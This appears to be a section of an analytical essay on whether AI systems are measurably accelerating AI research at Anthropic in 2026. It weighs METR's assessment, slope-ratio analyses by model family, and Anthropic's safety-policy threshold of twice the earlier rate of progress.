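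A change in which company leads can also make an aggregate grow faster, even when no single company's growth has sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes this for revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

nostalgebraist's explanation is simple, and it fits METR's view that factors other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The difficulty is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in early 2025, so the delay must apply to the scale of the training and not to the technique. It also leaves open what happened in 2026. METR thinks that AI now accounts for most of the speed-up, and if so, the effect of reinforcement learning must have faded while AI's contribution grew. The AECI can't distinguish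 that from one advance that kept working, because both predict the same steeper line.

Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if AI explains Anthropic's doubling, OpenAI should be getting a similar benefit, since its models are not far behind. OpenAI published figures in November 2026 that partly test this. They show that its researchers' use of coding tools and AI-generated text had risen about tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. This counts against a large speed-up from AI, but only if the number of experiments is a good measure of progress. Computing power limits how many experiments a researcher can run, and AI might help researchers choose better ones.

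Pretraining loss could provide another baseline. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a month after OpenAI's chief scientist published OpenAI's. He explains that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. If reinforcement learning alone caused the break, a company's AECI scores should start rising faster while its loss follows its earlier trend. A faster fall in loss would suggest better pretraining, but it wouldn't show whether people or AI made the improvement.

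### The same scores drawn by model family

METR's chart has one line through Anthropic's best models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw the chart in several ways, separating the public models from the internal ones and the Opus models from the larger Mythos models.

dprkay expected a jump when Mythos Preview arrived, followed by a moderately faster rate. METR's data contradict a jump with no later change, but a jump together with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits them quite well. Research takes time to benefit from a new model, so dprkay also tried a version in which the faster rate began ten weeks after the first Mythos Preview. The slope was then 1.69 times the earlier one.

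Allowing a jump lowers the slope ratio because a single line has to treat the jump as part of the rate. As an invented example, suppose a company gains 14 points a year, then jumps by 6 points with a larger model and gains 21 points a year from then on. Its lasting rate is 1.5 times the old one. This is what an analyst would find by comparing the total gain since the jump with the old rate:

| Time since the jump | Total gain | Ratio if the faster rate lasts | Ratio if the old rate returns |
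|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 16.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| One year | 27 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Two years | 48 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

(The total gain assumes that the faster rate lasts.) A jump of this size can make a company's progress look twice as fast for a year when the lasting increase is half as large. The two cases become easier to tell apart over time, because the jump makes up less of the total gain.

The choice between one line and a jump depends on how Anthropic trained Mythos Preview. METR's confidence about compute could mean that the model used no more compute than the trend would predict, which would remove one reason to expect a jump. dprkay also considers that it could mean only that compute was not growing faster than before, which would allow for a single large model. He still finds it hard not to assume a jump because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7.

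When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the rest, mostly Opus models, were improving by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. The smaller Opus models can't keep improving faster for long without overtaking the larger Mythos models, so at least one of these rates must change. dprkay suggests that the Opus models may be catching up because Anthropic can now train them on the outputs of Mythos models. As of Opus 4.7, the Opus family seemed to show no acceleration, but some months later it seemed to show more than the Mythos family.

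dprkay's tentative conclusion is that progress is now about twice as fast as before, but that the rate was closer to 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026. The same post warns that the error bars are large enough for the pattern to be noise. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring as a cause, and one of them thought it the most important. With the exponent implied by Anthropic's own figures, twice as many researchers would speed up progress by only about 14%, unless the new ones were unusually good.

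The scale also affects what "twice as fast" means. dprkay notes that steady growth on the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon, the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Suppose every 7 points doubled the time horizon. A steady gain of 14 points a year would then quadruple it each year, and each year's gain in hours would be four times the previous year's. Someone who measured progress in hours would see it accelerate every year, even though the index rose at a steady rate.

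### The twofold threshold

These differences matter because of the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July 2026. It has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
- AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

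Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The first condition requires choosing a baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, the recent rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier average of about 15. If reinforcement learning had raised the rate to 20 in late 2025, before AI contributed much, then 20 might be the fastest earlier rate. Anthropic would have to reach 40 points a year to double it, and 29 would be less than 1.5 times the baseline. Using 20 as the baseline depends on whether a few months count as sustained and on when AI's contribution became large.

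The second condition is easier to meet. As Cotra describes it, AI must be a plausible cause of the acceleration, but does not clearly have to account for the whole twofold increase. The condition might therefore be met even if AI alone had raised the rate only 1.7-fold.

METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence on this risk before. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but judged the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. It had also overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

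The next risk report, in August, stated that AI wrote a large majority of the code that Anthropic adopted. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. A commentary on cybersecurity, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company seemed less sure of this rating because its best tests of research tasks had become too easy for the models.

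A private version of the same report was less definite about the factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

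METR's point is strong because the data can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the interval is treated as a range of probabilities, even METR's later estimate of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, would leave roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

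Cotra reports that in the first week of November, Anthropic told prospective investors it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, the company announced in an amended securities filing that it had done so. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. The policy allows either basis, so Anthropic could meet the threshold without deciding whether the ratio for its existing models was 1.9 or 2.1.
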